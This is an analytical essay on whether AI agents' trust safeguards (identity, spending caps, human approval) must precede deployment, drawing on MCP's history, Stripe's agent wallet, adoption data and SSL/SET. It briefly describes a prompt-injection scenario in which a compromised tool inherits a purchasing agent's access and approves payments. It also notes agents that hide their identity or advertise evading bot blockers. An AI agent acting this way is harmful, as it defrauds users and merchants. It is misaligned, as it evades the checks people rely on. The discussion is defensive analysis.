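SSH is the closest parallel to agent identity. Its rivals needed a central key server or keys set up in advance, but SSH let users accept an unfamiliar machine's key the first time they connected. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", but users liked it, and a second version fixed many of the technical flaws. An airline could similarly accept an unknown agent's key for a cheap booking and use it to recognise the agent next time. That would be far easier than verifying a legal identity for every agent, though a dishonest owner could return with a new key.

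By these criteria, a complete identity system for agents would be hard to get adopted, because neither airlines nor developers gain much by adopting it first. SET, an elaborate 1990s standard for secure online card payments, failed even though the card companies backed it. A spending limit is much easier to introduce because one company can adopt it alone.

RFC 5218 is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the adoption claim, since insecure protocols plainly can become widely used. It is less informative about the harm claim because it measures success by deployment, so a protocol that spread widely and cost its users a lot of money would still count as a success. Its eight cases were also chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how often insecure protocols fail.

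The document warns that security flaws combined with limited extensibility tend to be "deadly" even for adoption, as they were for some early online games that could not stop players from cheating. A designer who leaves out safeguards therefore still has to make it possible to add them later. Attackers may also target agents soon after deployment. A new protocol is usually worth little to a thief, but an agent connected to someone's email and bank account gives access to things that thieves already want.

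Thaler and Aboba's account of the internet's protocol also supports the other side. Early adopters of IPv4, the "IP" in TCP/IP, could not switch gradually. IPv4 succeeded anyway because the network was small enough for everyone to change on the same day. If agents need a standard that works only when everyone adopts it, coordination will be easiest before there are millions of them.

### The race to ship first

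Companies that neglect security often look careless or greedy. In 2001, the security engineer Ross Anderson offered a different explanation. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that three features of software markets favour whoever ships first:

- A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.
- The first copy is expensive to produce and later copies are nearly free, so competition on price alone drives revenue towards zero.
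- Switching to another product is costly, so customers get locked in.

Together these tend to produce a single dominant firm. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a company's customer base is worth about as much as it would cost all the customers to switch. Hypothetically, if a million customers would each have to spend $50 to leave, they are worth about $50 million to the company. A rival that takes an extra year to improve security may find those customers already taken. Anderson calls the resulting approach the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and writes that it is perfectly rational in many such markets.

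Platforms also have to attract outside developers, and compulsory security makes developers' work harder. Anderson says this is why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. MCP fits the pattern fairly well. Hemanth HM reports that a developer can get a working connection in an afternoon, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had integrated the protocol within about four months of its release.

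This explains why companies ship first but does not justify it, and Anderson was not trying to. The paper is mainly about what happens when the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. Its first example is disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

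The cash machine example is the best reply to the case for shipping first, and it also weakens the argument that companies learn what they need to know by deploying. Banks in all four countries had real machines and real customers to learn from, but they differed in whether fraud cost them money. A company that ships an agent will learn quickly from losses it has to pay for, but it may not learn at all from losses that fall on its users or on an airline it has never dealt with.

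Lane (2025) makes this complaint about MCP in *No Auth on Initial MCP Was Not A Bug*, arguing that its creators deliberately left out authentication to give AI access to as much company data as possible, and that any resulting mess would be the customer's problem. Lane gives no direct evidence of that motive, and Soria Parra's account, that the first version ran only on the user's own machine, explains the omission at least as well. But the objection that customers are left to deal with the consequences does not depend on the motive. Soria Parra sensibly advises companies to keep a list of trusted servers, verify each one and use nothing else, but this still leaves the work with the companies that adopt the protocol.

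Anderson also gives a reason to doubt that version 3 will be right. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to hit any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has almost certainly missed the bug the attacker found. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but the paper's assumptions imply the lower figures.) The same arithmetic suggests that testing is unlikely to find every flaw before release. It helps to keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly, but Anderson expected platform companies to resist this because it would make applications harder to develop.

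### What building first would cost

The most obvious drawback of waiting for standards is delay. People who could have used agents go without them, and nobody can say for how long. MCP's creators worried about "death by committee" and about formal processes that would slow down a fast-moving field. In January 2026, the IETF was still working out which parts of agent communication to standardise, according to its post *Agentic AI communications* (2026).

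Hemanth HM contrasts the nine years between the first TCP/IP paper and the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP with the single year between MCP's release and its transfer to the Linux Foundation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because changing a protocol's owner is much easier than moving a whole network to a new protocol. Hemanth HM admires fast protocols but would let security, a part of the trust infrastructure, develop slowly. OAuth 2.1 has been a draft since 2020, and Hemanth HM thinks that is good because nobody wants login security to change every week.

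A delay would also bind only the people who accept it. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab calls agents "a technique, like calculus, not a service, like Uber". Anyone with a language model, a simple control loop and some software tools can build one. An agreement to wait might hold back large companies but not hobbyists or criminals, although merchants could still refuse to deal with unknown agents.

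A standard can also lock in an early guess. In 2025 MCP's creators believed that the future of agents lay in stateful connections, in which a server keeps track of an ongoing session with each client. They kept that design even though it made servers harder to run. In 2026 Soria Parra described to MLOps Community a release that made the protocol fully stateless, calling it "probably the biggest change we've ever done". If regulators had required companies to certify their systems against the 2025 design, many would have had to start again.

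Yet MCP did make that change, when a very large number of developers were already using it. If a popular protocol can replace a basic part of its design within two years, that counts against the retrofit claim. It also makes the fear that an early trust standard would freeze less persuasive, because its maintainers could revise it too. MCP had advantages that other protocols may lack, including active maintainers and backing from the biggest AI companies. MCP is also becoming more formal as it grows. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets out two releases a year, with planning for each starting eight months ahead.

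The last drawback is that whoever issues the credentials gains control. The issuer can decide which agents get to trade, and may see where they go. Anderson's example is Microsoft Passport, a service that let people log in to many websites with one account. Every login went through Microsoft's server, so the company could collect data on shopping habits across all the participating sites. Microsoft also initially required those sites to run its server software. Anderson concluded that Passport was less a security product than a "play for control". Passport also stored the card details of its 40 million users in one place, which made it a huge target for thieves.

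An agent registry could develop the same way. If one AI company ran it, a small developer might need a competitor's permission to reach customers. Soria Parra calls a central authority for MCP "problematic" and points out that even a sound certificate proves only who someone is, not whether they are "shady".

Independent certifiers would only partly solve the problem. Anderson says the US government once evaluated the security of products it intended to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria system, vendors chose and paid the evaluators, so they could shop around for the easiest examination. The system did not work satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases in which Anderson was involved. If certifiers of AI agents depended on fees from agent companies, they would have the same incentive to be lenient.

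But shipping first does not keep gatekeepers out either. Anderson's own theory predicts that the winner of the race will dominate, and Hemanth HM worries that large companies already control the software and distribution that new agent protocols depend on. Google launched its agent shopping protocol in January 2026 with more than 20 partners, including Walmart and Shopify, while an individual with a better idea would struggle to get noticed. The risk is probably greatest when a government requires a credential that only one or two companies can issue, because merchants and developers then have no alternative.

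## A middle position, and the questions that divide the three views

Some people take a position between building the infrastructure first and deploying first. They would release agents now for tasks where mistakes do little harm, hold them back where mistakes could do serious harm, and extend them to riskier tasks as safeguards improve. The right safeguards would depend on how much harm an agent could do and whose agents it deals with.

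### Matching safeguards to the stakes

Six cyber-security agencies from five countries support a version of this view. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under this guidance, organisations should then increase an agent's access and independence in steps, and reduce them after failures. A human should approve any action that has a large impact or is hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, the agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, but they do not ask anyone to wait for a shared identity system.

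*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases the criteria for releasing an agent on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of the field it works in. A capable agent can be given limited autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can find and repair gaps in a company's data by itself, but a human supervisor must approve consequential repairs because one bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for assessing companies' agents, has five levels, from an agent confined to a test environment to one that runs whole workflows under continuous monitoring. It recommends that most companies start with agents that only summarise information or prepare actions for a person to approve.

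But people can misjudge the stakes. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments. To judge the stakes correctly, the company would have had to look at everything the agent could do, not just at the tool.

### Which safeguards can wait

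Chan and colleagues do not rank their nine components, but they explain that some depend on adoption by others. Oversight layers and rollbacks help even if only one company adopts them, but an agent ID is useful only if the other party can recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations with few resources might start with safeguards that don't need wide adoption.

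They also think commitment devices could wait, because these are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. In mid-2026, companies were mostly not using agents that way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which drew on consultations with a selection of Australian and other industry representatives, found that companies rarely designed their agents to coordinate with each other.

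Agent channels may be more urgent. In 2025 agents struggled with websites designed for people, so a separate channel that worked better would have attracted them. Chan and colleagues warned that this advantage could disappear as agents improved. By 2026, agents built with OpenClaw could check in to flights on the open web. An airline that wants agents to use a separate channel may now have to require it or offer something extra, such as faster service.

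Companies may also fail to supply a safeguard that works on its own. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies could hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the companies money, such as making purchases.

### Who governs the agents

The setting determines who can apply a safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Applied to airlines, they look like this:

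| Tier | Example | Who can apply safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An airline's refund agent passes cases to the airline's own fraud-checking agent | The airline, across the whole system |
| Several organisations share rules | Agents from airlines and travel agencies trade in one booking marketplace | The marketplace can require joint testing and incident reports, but each member controls only its own agents |
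| Open environment | A stranger's agent contacts the airline over the internet | Each side controls its own agent, and nobody can make the other side adopt a standard |

An organisation chooses which tier to operate in. If it chooses an open environment, it can restrict its agent so tightly that even a hostile counterparty can't make the agent do much harm, for example by letting it answer questions only from approved documents. Or it can give the agent broad powers and adopt voluntary standards for finding counterparties and checking that they are trustworthy. Only the first option is practical for most organisations today, because the registries and reputation systems that the second requires are largely immature.

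The claim that trust infrastructure must come first could therefore hold in one tier but not in another. An airline does not need a global identity system to supervise its own refund agent, and a marketplace can write its rules before it opens. Under the middle position, agents in open environments would have only narrow powers until shared systems exist.

Many companies already seem to behave this way. The industry representatives described using agents mainly for internal work that staff or software can check, and for customer-facing jobs that are narrow and strictly limited. But a consumer who installs OpenClaw at home doesn't need a risk department's approval, and may give the agent wide powers without considering what could go wrong.

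### Spending caps and human approval

Payment companies have begun to release agents in stages. In 2026 Stripe launched a wallet for agents through Link, its consumer payment service. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that users had to approve every purchase at launch, and that Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could buy without asking.

In Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent submits a request with the amount and the reason for the purchase. If the customer approves it within 30 minutes, the Link wallet issues a single-use payment credential. If shipping costs raise the price, the agent has to ask again. The wallet can also limit spending per transaction, per day and per 30 days. Stripe says Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses the same wallet and asks users to approve the total for every purchase.

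Link also advertises a later stage, in which the user approves a budget and the agent handles the rest. Hill named no test that the first stage had to pass before this one began. Without such a test, outsiders can't tell whether a company removed a restriction because the evidence supported it or because customers found it annoying.

A spending cap is useful because it limits the loss whatever the cause. If a traveller's agent can spend only $400, a prompt injection can't cost the traveller $4,000. But an agent can stay within its limit and still exceed its authority, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. For example, an agent with $2,000 for train tickets might spend it all on hotel upgrades. Financial technology companies are building cards for different kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget. A spending cap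 also wouldn't stop an agent from leaking passport details.

### When competitors skip a stage

Companies may abandon the stages because each one puts the company that observes it at a disadvantage to a rival that skips it and reaches customers sooner. This has happened with AI developers' safety policies, although those policies deal with catastrophic risks from powerful models, not shopping agents. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral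 commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

OpenAI left itself a similar exception. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

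The objection is weaker when a safeguard protects the company that pays for it. An airline that caps how much its refund agent can pay out saves its own money, so it has little reason to stop even if a rival is careless. Banks can also impose limits on agents they don't control. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with cards that customers give them. A block like this could apply to an agent on a hobbyist's laptop as well as to one from a large company, though the hobbyist could switch to another bank's card.

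*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for a limit set by a regulator. It distinguishes learning by doing, which risks scaling up something harmful, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. In its model, a firm knows at least as much about a technology as the regulator does, but may not bear all the harm it causes. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period, based on what the regulator has learned so far. The firm can go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

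For agents, the cap might be on the value of transactions or the number of users. But the model has only one firm, so it leaves out the problem of competitors. It also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. That assumption fits a protocol that thousands of companies depend on better than it fits a refund agent that one airline can switch off.

### Deploy now or wait: a worked example

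A calculation with invented numbers shows where the three views differ. Suppose agents produce $10 million a month in benefits and $4 million a month in losses. Building safeguards first costs $10 million and takes a year, during which nobody can use agents. Adding them after a year of use costs $30 million. Either way, the safeguards prevent all losses once they are in place.

| Policy | Total after one year | Gain in each later month |
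|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, retrofit after a year | 120 − 48 − 30 = 42 | 10 |
| Deploy now, never retrofit | 120 − 48 = 72 | 6 |
| Wait and build first | −10 | 10 |

If the retrofit works, early deployment permanently leads by 52, even though the safeguards cost three times as much. The retrofit would have to cost more than 82 for waiting to win. If the retrofit never happens, early deployment leads by 82 after the first year, but the lead shrinks by 4 a month and is gone after another 20.5 months.

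Nobody knows which of these will happen. If the retrofit never happens, early deployment is 158 behind by the end of the sixth year. Over that period, deploying early is the better bet only if the chance of a successful retrofit is above about 75%.

A retrofit may not happen even when it is clearly worth doing. This one saves 4 a month, so it pays for itself in seven and a half months. But if the companies paying for it bear only 1 of that 4 in losses, they need 30 months to recover the cost. The same problem arose with the British banks whose customers paid for cash machine fraud.

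The result also depends on the size of the losses. If they were 9 a month, agents would still do slightly more good than harm, but waiting would beat early deployment by 8 even if the retrofit succeeded. But if people wait a year and the safeguards they build don't work, they have given up a net gain of 72 and spent 10 for nothing.

The middle position would allow restricted use during the year it takes to build the safeguards. If restricted agents produce 6 a month in benefits and 1 in losses, the total after a year is 60 − 10 = 50, which is higher than under any other policy except never retrofitting, and each later month brings the full 10. If the restrictions reduce the monthly benefits to 5, the total is 38. That is 4 less than with a successful retrofit, but the difference may be worth accepting to avoid relying on one.

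### Five questions for the evidence

The three views disagree mainly about which numbers belong in this calculation. Each makes different predictions:

| Question | Build first | Ship first | Match safeguards to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does missing trust stop growth? | Agents stall, or stay out of valuable transactions | Agents spread, and safeguards follow demand | Agents spread quickly in cheap, reversible tasks and slowly in expensive ones |
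| What does early shipping cost? | Serious losses, often for people who can't recover them | Modest losses that companies learn from | Losses concentrated where agents have broad powers and few limits |
| Can safeguards be added later? | Insecure methods survive long after better ones exist | Popular systems become secure once problems appear | Retrofits work where one party is in charge and drag on where nobody is |
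| Can they be designed in advance? | Most harm comes from threats that designers already knew about | Early designs miss important problems or go unused | Caps and approvals work from the start, but shared identity and reputation systems need experience |
| Are agents a special case? | Their speed and disposable identities make earlier successes a poor guide | They follow the pattern of earlier software | They differ mainly when they deal with strangers' agents |

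Total growth cannot settle the first question, because the lemons problem may keep agents out of only expensive purchases. Refusals such as JPMorgan's don't settle it either, since they may show that a lack of trust is stopping growth or that a bank wants customers to pay in a safer way.

Only losses that the proposed infrastructure would have prevented count towards the second question. The third question matters most in the worked example, because its answer can reverse the result. The fourth determines whether waiting would help. The fifth affects how much weight to give the history of earlier technologies, and it could favour either side, because agents can spread damage faster than older software but AI could also speed up the repairs.

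The middle position is the hardest of the three to test, because if an agent causes a disaster, supporters of the position can always say afterwards that the task was high-risk. They make a testable prediction only if they say in advance which tasks are safe enough to start with and what would make them stop.

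## Whether AI agents have spread without trust infrastructure

By late 2026, AI agents had spread very quickly in software development but had barely begun to do people's shopping. The growth in software development rules out the simplest form of the adoption claim, that agents cannot scale without trust infrastructure. The tiny amount of shopping could still support a narrower form, that agents stay out of valuable transactions without it, but only if a lack of trust is what keeps them out.

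### Software work and personal assistants

MCP is the easiest part of the agent ecosystem to count. Its software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to connect their products to it, were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). A year earlier, the monthly figure was just over 90 million. Downloads overstate the number of people using the kits, because a company's automated systems may download the same library every time they test a program.

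Most published MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents, get little use. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 of them on 5 December 2026 and had install counts for 24,806. Ten servers accounted for about 64 million of the 99 million installs over 30 days. The servers with install counts outside the top 200 averaged about 600 each.

Counting how often agents call these tools comes closer to measuring real use. MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation, which now houses MCP, explains that OpenAI was making more tools available and that one request often triggers several calls. The multiple may also be so large because the January level was very low. At Railway, a cloud hosting company, daily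 MCP users grew more than sixfold between July and August. Many of their requests were to deploy software or read its logs, which looks more like routine work than experimentation.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by what they let an agent do. Servers for software and IT work received 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or clicking a button on a website, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these served occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. (Stein rated the stakes with a survey in which workers judged the consequences of their own decisions, so the ratings are rough.)

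Finance was the main exception. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But publishing a server takes little effort, especially now that AI helps write most new ones, and a published server may have no users. Business, finance and customer service together made up 14% of servers but only 5% of downloads.

Personal agents have also attracted many people. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), from the AI-written news digest ClawBeat, reports 4.7 million downloads in one week, though one person can download a program many times. OpenClaw grew this fast despite the harmful skills in its repository.

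Security fears led Meta and other AI companies to restrict OpenClaw in February 2026, according to a headline linked in Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). Public interest, measured by Google searches, peaked in March and then fell substantially, as Franzen notes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026). Searches usually fall once a product stops being news, so the decline may not mean that people lost trust in OpenClaw. Individuals had already adopted it when its developers announced version 2.0 at the end of August. That version strengthened the safeguards for companies by adding stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, permissions for different roles, approval controls and auditing.

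Meta released its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and acknowledged that OpenClaw had heavily inspired it. Muse had more than 500,000 users and handled two million prompts in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). Many of those users were probably just trying it out, since they averaged only about four prompts each.

### The AI Agent Index

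The best evidence that most of these agents spread without trust infrastructure in place comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026. The index covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each could carry out general tasks with limited supervision, required no programming skills to use, and was either popular or made by a major developer. The index has 45 fields for each agent, including who is accountable for it, how users can stop it and how it identifies itself to websites.

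The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable identifiers that a website can check | 7 |
| Imitate ordinary browser traffic | 6 |
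| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |
| No public information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Support MCP | 20 |
| Support A2A, for calls between agents | 6 |

The agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature does not identify the customer who sent it.

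Agents that identify themselves risk being blocked, which gives developers a reason to leave their agents unidentified. The makers of one agent, Browser Use, advertise that it can get past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. An airline that wanted to allow honest agents and block the rest would have had little information to tell them apart.

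The results are better for safeguards that protect the user. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents, and four of the five browser agents asked for approval before risky steps such as payments. Thaler and Aboba's account of successful protocols would predict this, since a stop button is useful even if nobody else adopts one.

A blank field may mean that a company has a safeguard and hasn't described it, so the AI Agent Index probably overstates how many safeguards are missing. It also only includes information up to 31 December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and Meta released Muse. Its website presents the 2025 edition as the updated one.

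### Black Friday 2026

Shopping is a better test of the adoption claim because agents spend money at businesses that may know nothing about them. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days, so agents' share was about 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the share at about one order in 6,150. Most shoppers did, however, let AI help them choose, as that title indicates.

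But agents' purchases were growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season, and that weekly orders rose sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November. Forter sells fraud prevention to online merchants, so it benefits if they think agents are arriving in large numbers. Its figures also come from merchants that already pay for fraud screening, who may be more willing than others to accept orders from agents.

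The share of agents' orders placed through stores' ordinary web pages rose from 15% in the second week of September to 80% in the last week of November. On these pages, an agent fills in the forms as a person would. The other orders went through commerce protocols, in which the store gives the agent a checkout designed for it and knows that an agent is buying. Since total orders grew sixteenfold, orders through protocols roughly quadrupled, while orders through ordinary pages grew about 85-fold.

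Muse, which uses ordinary pages, accounted for most of the change. It placed 53% of agents' orders in the last week of November. ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in the Index that signed its requests, placed 2%. Muse can try to buy from a store that has done nothing to prepare, whereas a protocol works only at stores that support it. If merchants' need to identify agents had been the main obstacle, the protocols should have gained ground.

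The Link wallet and its approval step give Muse's purchases some protection, but neither requires the merchant to recognise the agent. Muse is therefore evidence that agents can spread without shared identity, but not that they can spread without any safeguards.

The lemons argument also implies that agents would mostly make cheap purchases. On Forter's network, the average agent order during the peak season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over the 90 days to late November, 10% of agent orders exceeded $500, and the average travel order was $509. Agents may be more useful for purchases that need a lot of research, and human approval makes a $500 order less risky. Still, merchants and customers did not limit agents to small purchases, which counts against both the adoption claim and the middle position's prediction that agents would spread slowly in expensive tasks.

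### What people say is stopping them

Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports survey findings that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. The gap seems to measure the business that agents lose because people don't trust them.

Distrust probably doesn't fully explain why agents place so few orders. If the 23% who trust AI with transactions shopped as often as everyone else and let agents make just one in every hundred of their purchases, agents would place about one order in 430, which is 14 times the share that Manic reports. Most people who say they trust AI to buy things are evidently not asking it to, so something else must be holding them back. For some, it may be a practical obstacle, such as a bank that blocks agents or an agent that isn't available in their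 country.

Companies also name security as an obstacle. Nevermined, which sells payment infrastructure for agents, cites a figure that 50% of respondents named security complexity as their top challenge with MCP, and adds that this creates demand for "tamper-proof metering solutions". The figure means little without knowing who answered and what options they were given.

The wording also matters, because a "challenge" may be something that a company deals with while using MCP rather than a reason to avoid it. A company that has connected agents to 50 systems will have more security problems to report than one that has connected none, so complaints about security could rise with adoption. Respondents may also prefer answers that make them look good. For example, an executive may say that security concerns are delaying the company's agents, which sounds prudent, rather than admit that nobody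 could find a use for them.

Companies' behavior is better evidence, but it is also easy to misread. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) finds that companies using AI governance tools put more than 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that don't. This would strongly support the adoption claim if the tools caused the difference, but a company with dozens of AI projects has more need for governance tools than a company with one, and large companies are likely to have more projects and more tools. The data also come from Databricks' own platform, and Databricks sells governance tools.

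It is also hard to tell how many companies have moved beyond experiments. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents. That figure could include companies where one team briefly tested a chatbot as well as companies where agents handle every refund.

A more convincing test would change one safeguard and nothing else. For example, a bank could promise a random half of its customers refunds for agents' mistakes, then compare how much each half bought through agents. Without such a test, it is hard to separate missing trust from other possible explanations.

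### Missing trust, unreliable agents or weak demand

Brian Stempeck, co-founder of a company that tracks how AI models portray brands, calls the growth of shopping through agents disappointing. Weak demand probably explains much of the slow start. Many people enjoy shopping, and ordering from a familiar website takes only a minute or two. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, says agents can solve shopping but that it is "not really a problem to be solved".

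However, agents that ordinary people can easily use to shop are very new. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called them "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try them seem to come back. Stripe has an interest in saying so, but repeat customers would suggest that the agents work well enough for some purchases. Forter's growth figures fit a new technology better than they fit demand that has already reached its limit. Next year's Black Friday should make it much clearer which explanation is right.

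Missing trust still holds back some purchases. JPMorgan's block and United's ban prevent some directly, and Landymore links to a November TechCrunch report that more banks are telling customers who use agents that they are on their own, even if they get hacked. A customer who knows this has good reason not to let an agent buy a $2,000 laptop. Meta also has a strong incentive to fix the problem, since Muse is free and Meta hopes to fund it with fees on purchases.

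Unreliability is harder to separate from missing trust infrastructure because each makes the other more serious. A traveller can do without a refund scheme if the agent almost never books the wrong flight, and can tolerate an error-prone agent if every mistake is free to undo. Better models would reduce the need for recourse after honest mistakes, but not after fraud.

This may help explain why agents spread first in software. Long before agents arrived, programmers could run code to see whether it worked and use version control, which records every change, to restore an earlier version. Online shoppers can similarly return goods and dispute card payments, although nobody has fully settled how these protections apply to agents. Agents did not have to wait for new trust infrastructure in either field, but they may have relied heavily on what already existed. An agent that sends cryptocurrency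 or deletes a company's only copy of a database has no such protection.

Regulated work is harder to assess because much of it happens on private systems. The public tools that Stein examined included some for managing medication, filing taxes and drafting legal documents, but in high-stakes occupations the tools usually helped with the safer parts of the job. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. A better agent ID would not remove the legal requirement for a qualified person to prescribe a drug. Before letting an agent prescribe, regulators would need evidence that it rarely makes dangerous mistakes and a rule about who is responsible when it does. Trust infrastructure could provide records for both purposes, so its absence may slow the adoption of agents more in regulated work than in shopping.

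Agents still seem to do little business with other companies' agents, which is where a shared identity system would matter most. Only six agents in the Index supported A2A, all of them products for businesses. On Forter's network, agents bought through stores' checkouts, and in the Travelport demonstration the agent dealt with the airline's ordinary sales systems. A lack of trust could be keeping agents from negotiating with strangers' agents, but most companies may have no reason to want that yet.

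## Whether online commerce needed trust mechanisms in order to grow

People who want trust infrastructure built first often point to online shopping. Chan and colleagues write that secure transactions over HTTPS enable an e-commerce market worth trillions of dollars. Visa (2019), which profits from card payments, credits secure digital payments with getting the industry started, and puts global online retail sales in 2018 at $2.8 trillion.

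Encryption arrived before nearly all of that growth, but it was only one of several protections shoppers had. Some of the most important were older than the web.

### The first web sales

On 11 August 1994, Phil Brandenberger bought a Sting CD from a startup called Net Market for $12.48 plus shipping. According to *Attention Shoppers*, a New York Times report (Lewis, 1994), this was apparently the first retail sale on the internet to use readily available strong encryption. Experts had long considered such security a "necessary first step" before online sales could become common. Cathy Medich, who ran an industry group called CommerceNet, told Lewis that most companies wanted security before they made major commitments.

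But Net Market had already been selling CDs, flowers and books for several months without encryption. Smithsonian Magazine notes that another site, the Internet Shopping Network, claims to have started selling computer equipment about a month before the sale of the Sting CD. Some people, though very few, were clearly willing to shop online before it was secure.

Net Market's encryption was also too awkward for most people. A buyer needed a Unix workstation, a specialised browser and an encryption program that took technical skill to download. Netscape solved this problem by building SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) into its web browser. SSL was first released publicly in early 1995. HTTPS is ordinary web traffic sent through SSL or its successor, TLS.

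When a buyer opens a secure page, the shop's server sends a certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches for the server's encryption key. The browser checks the certificate with the authority's key, which came with the browser. The two computers then agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other. The buyer doesn't have to register, install anything or prove who they are.

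SSL was available before Amazon opened in July 1995 and eBay that September, but online retail grew later. *Making Sense of Payments Policy in the Information Age*, a 2004 draft by Mann, describes online retail five years earlier as "truly insignificant" and cites US online sales of $16 billion in the seven weeks before Christmas 2003.

This order of events fits the case for building trust infrastructure first, but it doesn't prove that the growth depended on SSL, because nobody knows how online commerce would have grown without it. SSL was also a very small piece of infrastructure. Shops used it mainly on the pages that took card details, and most of the web stayed unencrypted for another two decades.

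### Why SSL beat a more secure standard

SSL protects a card number only on its way to the shop. The shop can read the number and may store it carelessly. Around 2001, thieves stole about a million card numbers from websites whose managers hadn't installed free security patches. SSL also doesn't verify that the shop is honest or that the buyer owns the card.

Visa and Mastercard designed a standard that addressed all of this, called Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). They announced it in 1996 and published the specification in 1997, and American Express, IBM, Microsoft and Netscape also backed it. American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* reports that SET, if anything, had been expected to "open the floodgates" of online shopping.

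SET required buyers to register first. Paulson (2002), in *Verifying the SET Protocol*, describes three exchanges between the buyer's computer and a certification authority:

1. The buyer asks to register and receives the authority's public keys.
2. The buyer sends the card number, and the authority sends back the right application form for the bank that issued the card.
3. The buyer returns the form with a secret number and the public half of a new signature key. If the bank approves, the authority issues a certificate for that key.

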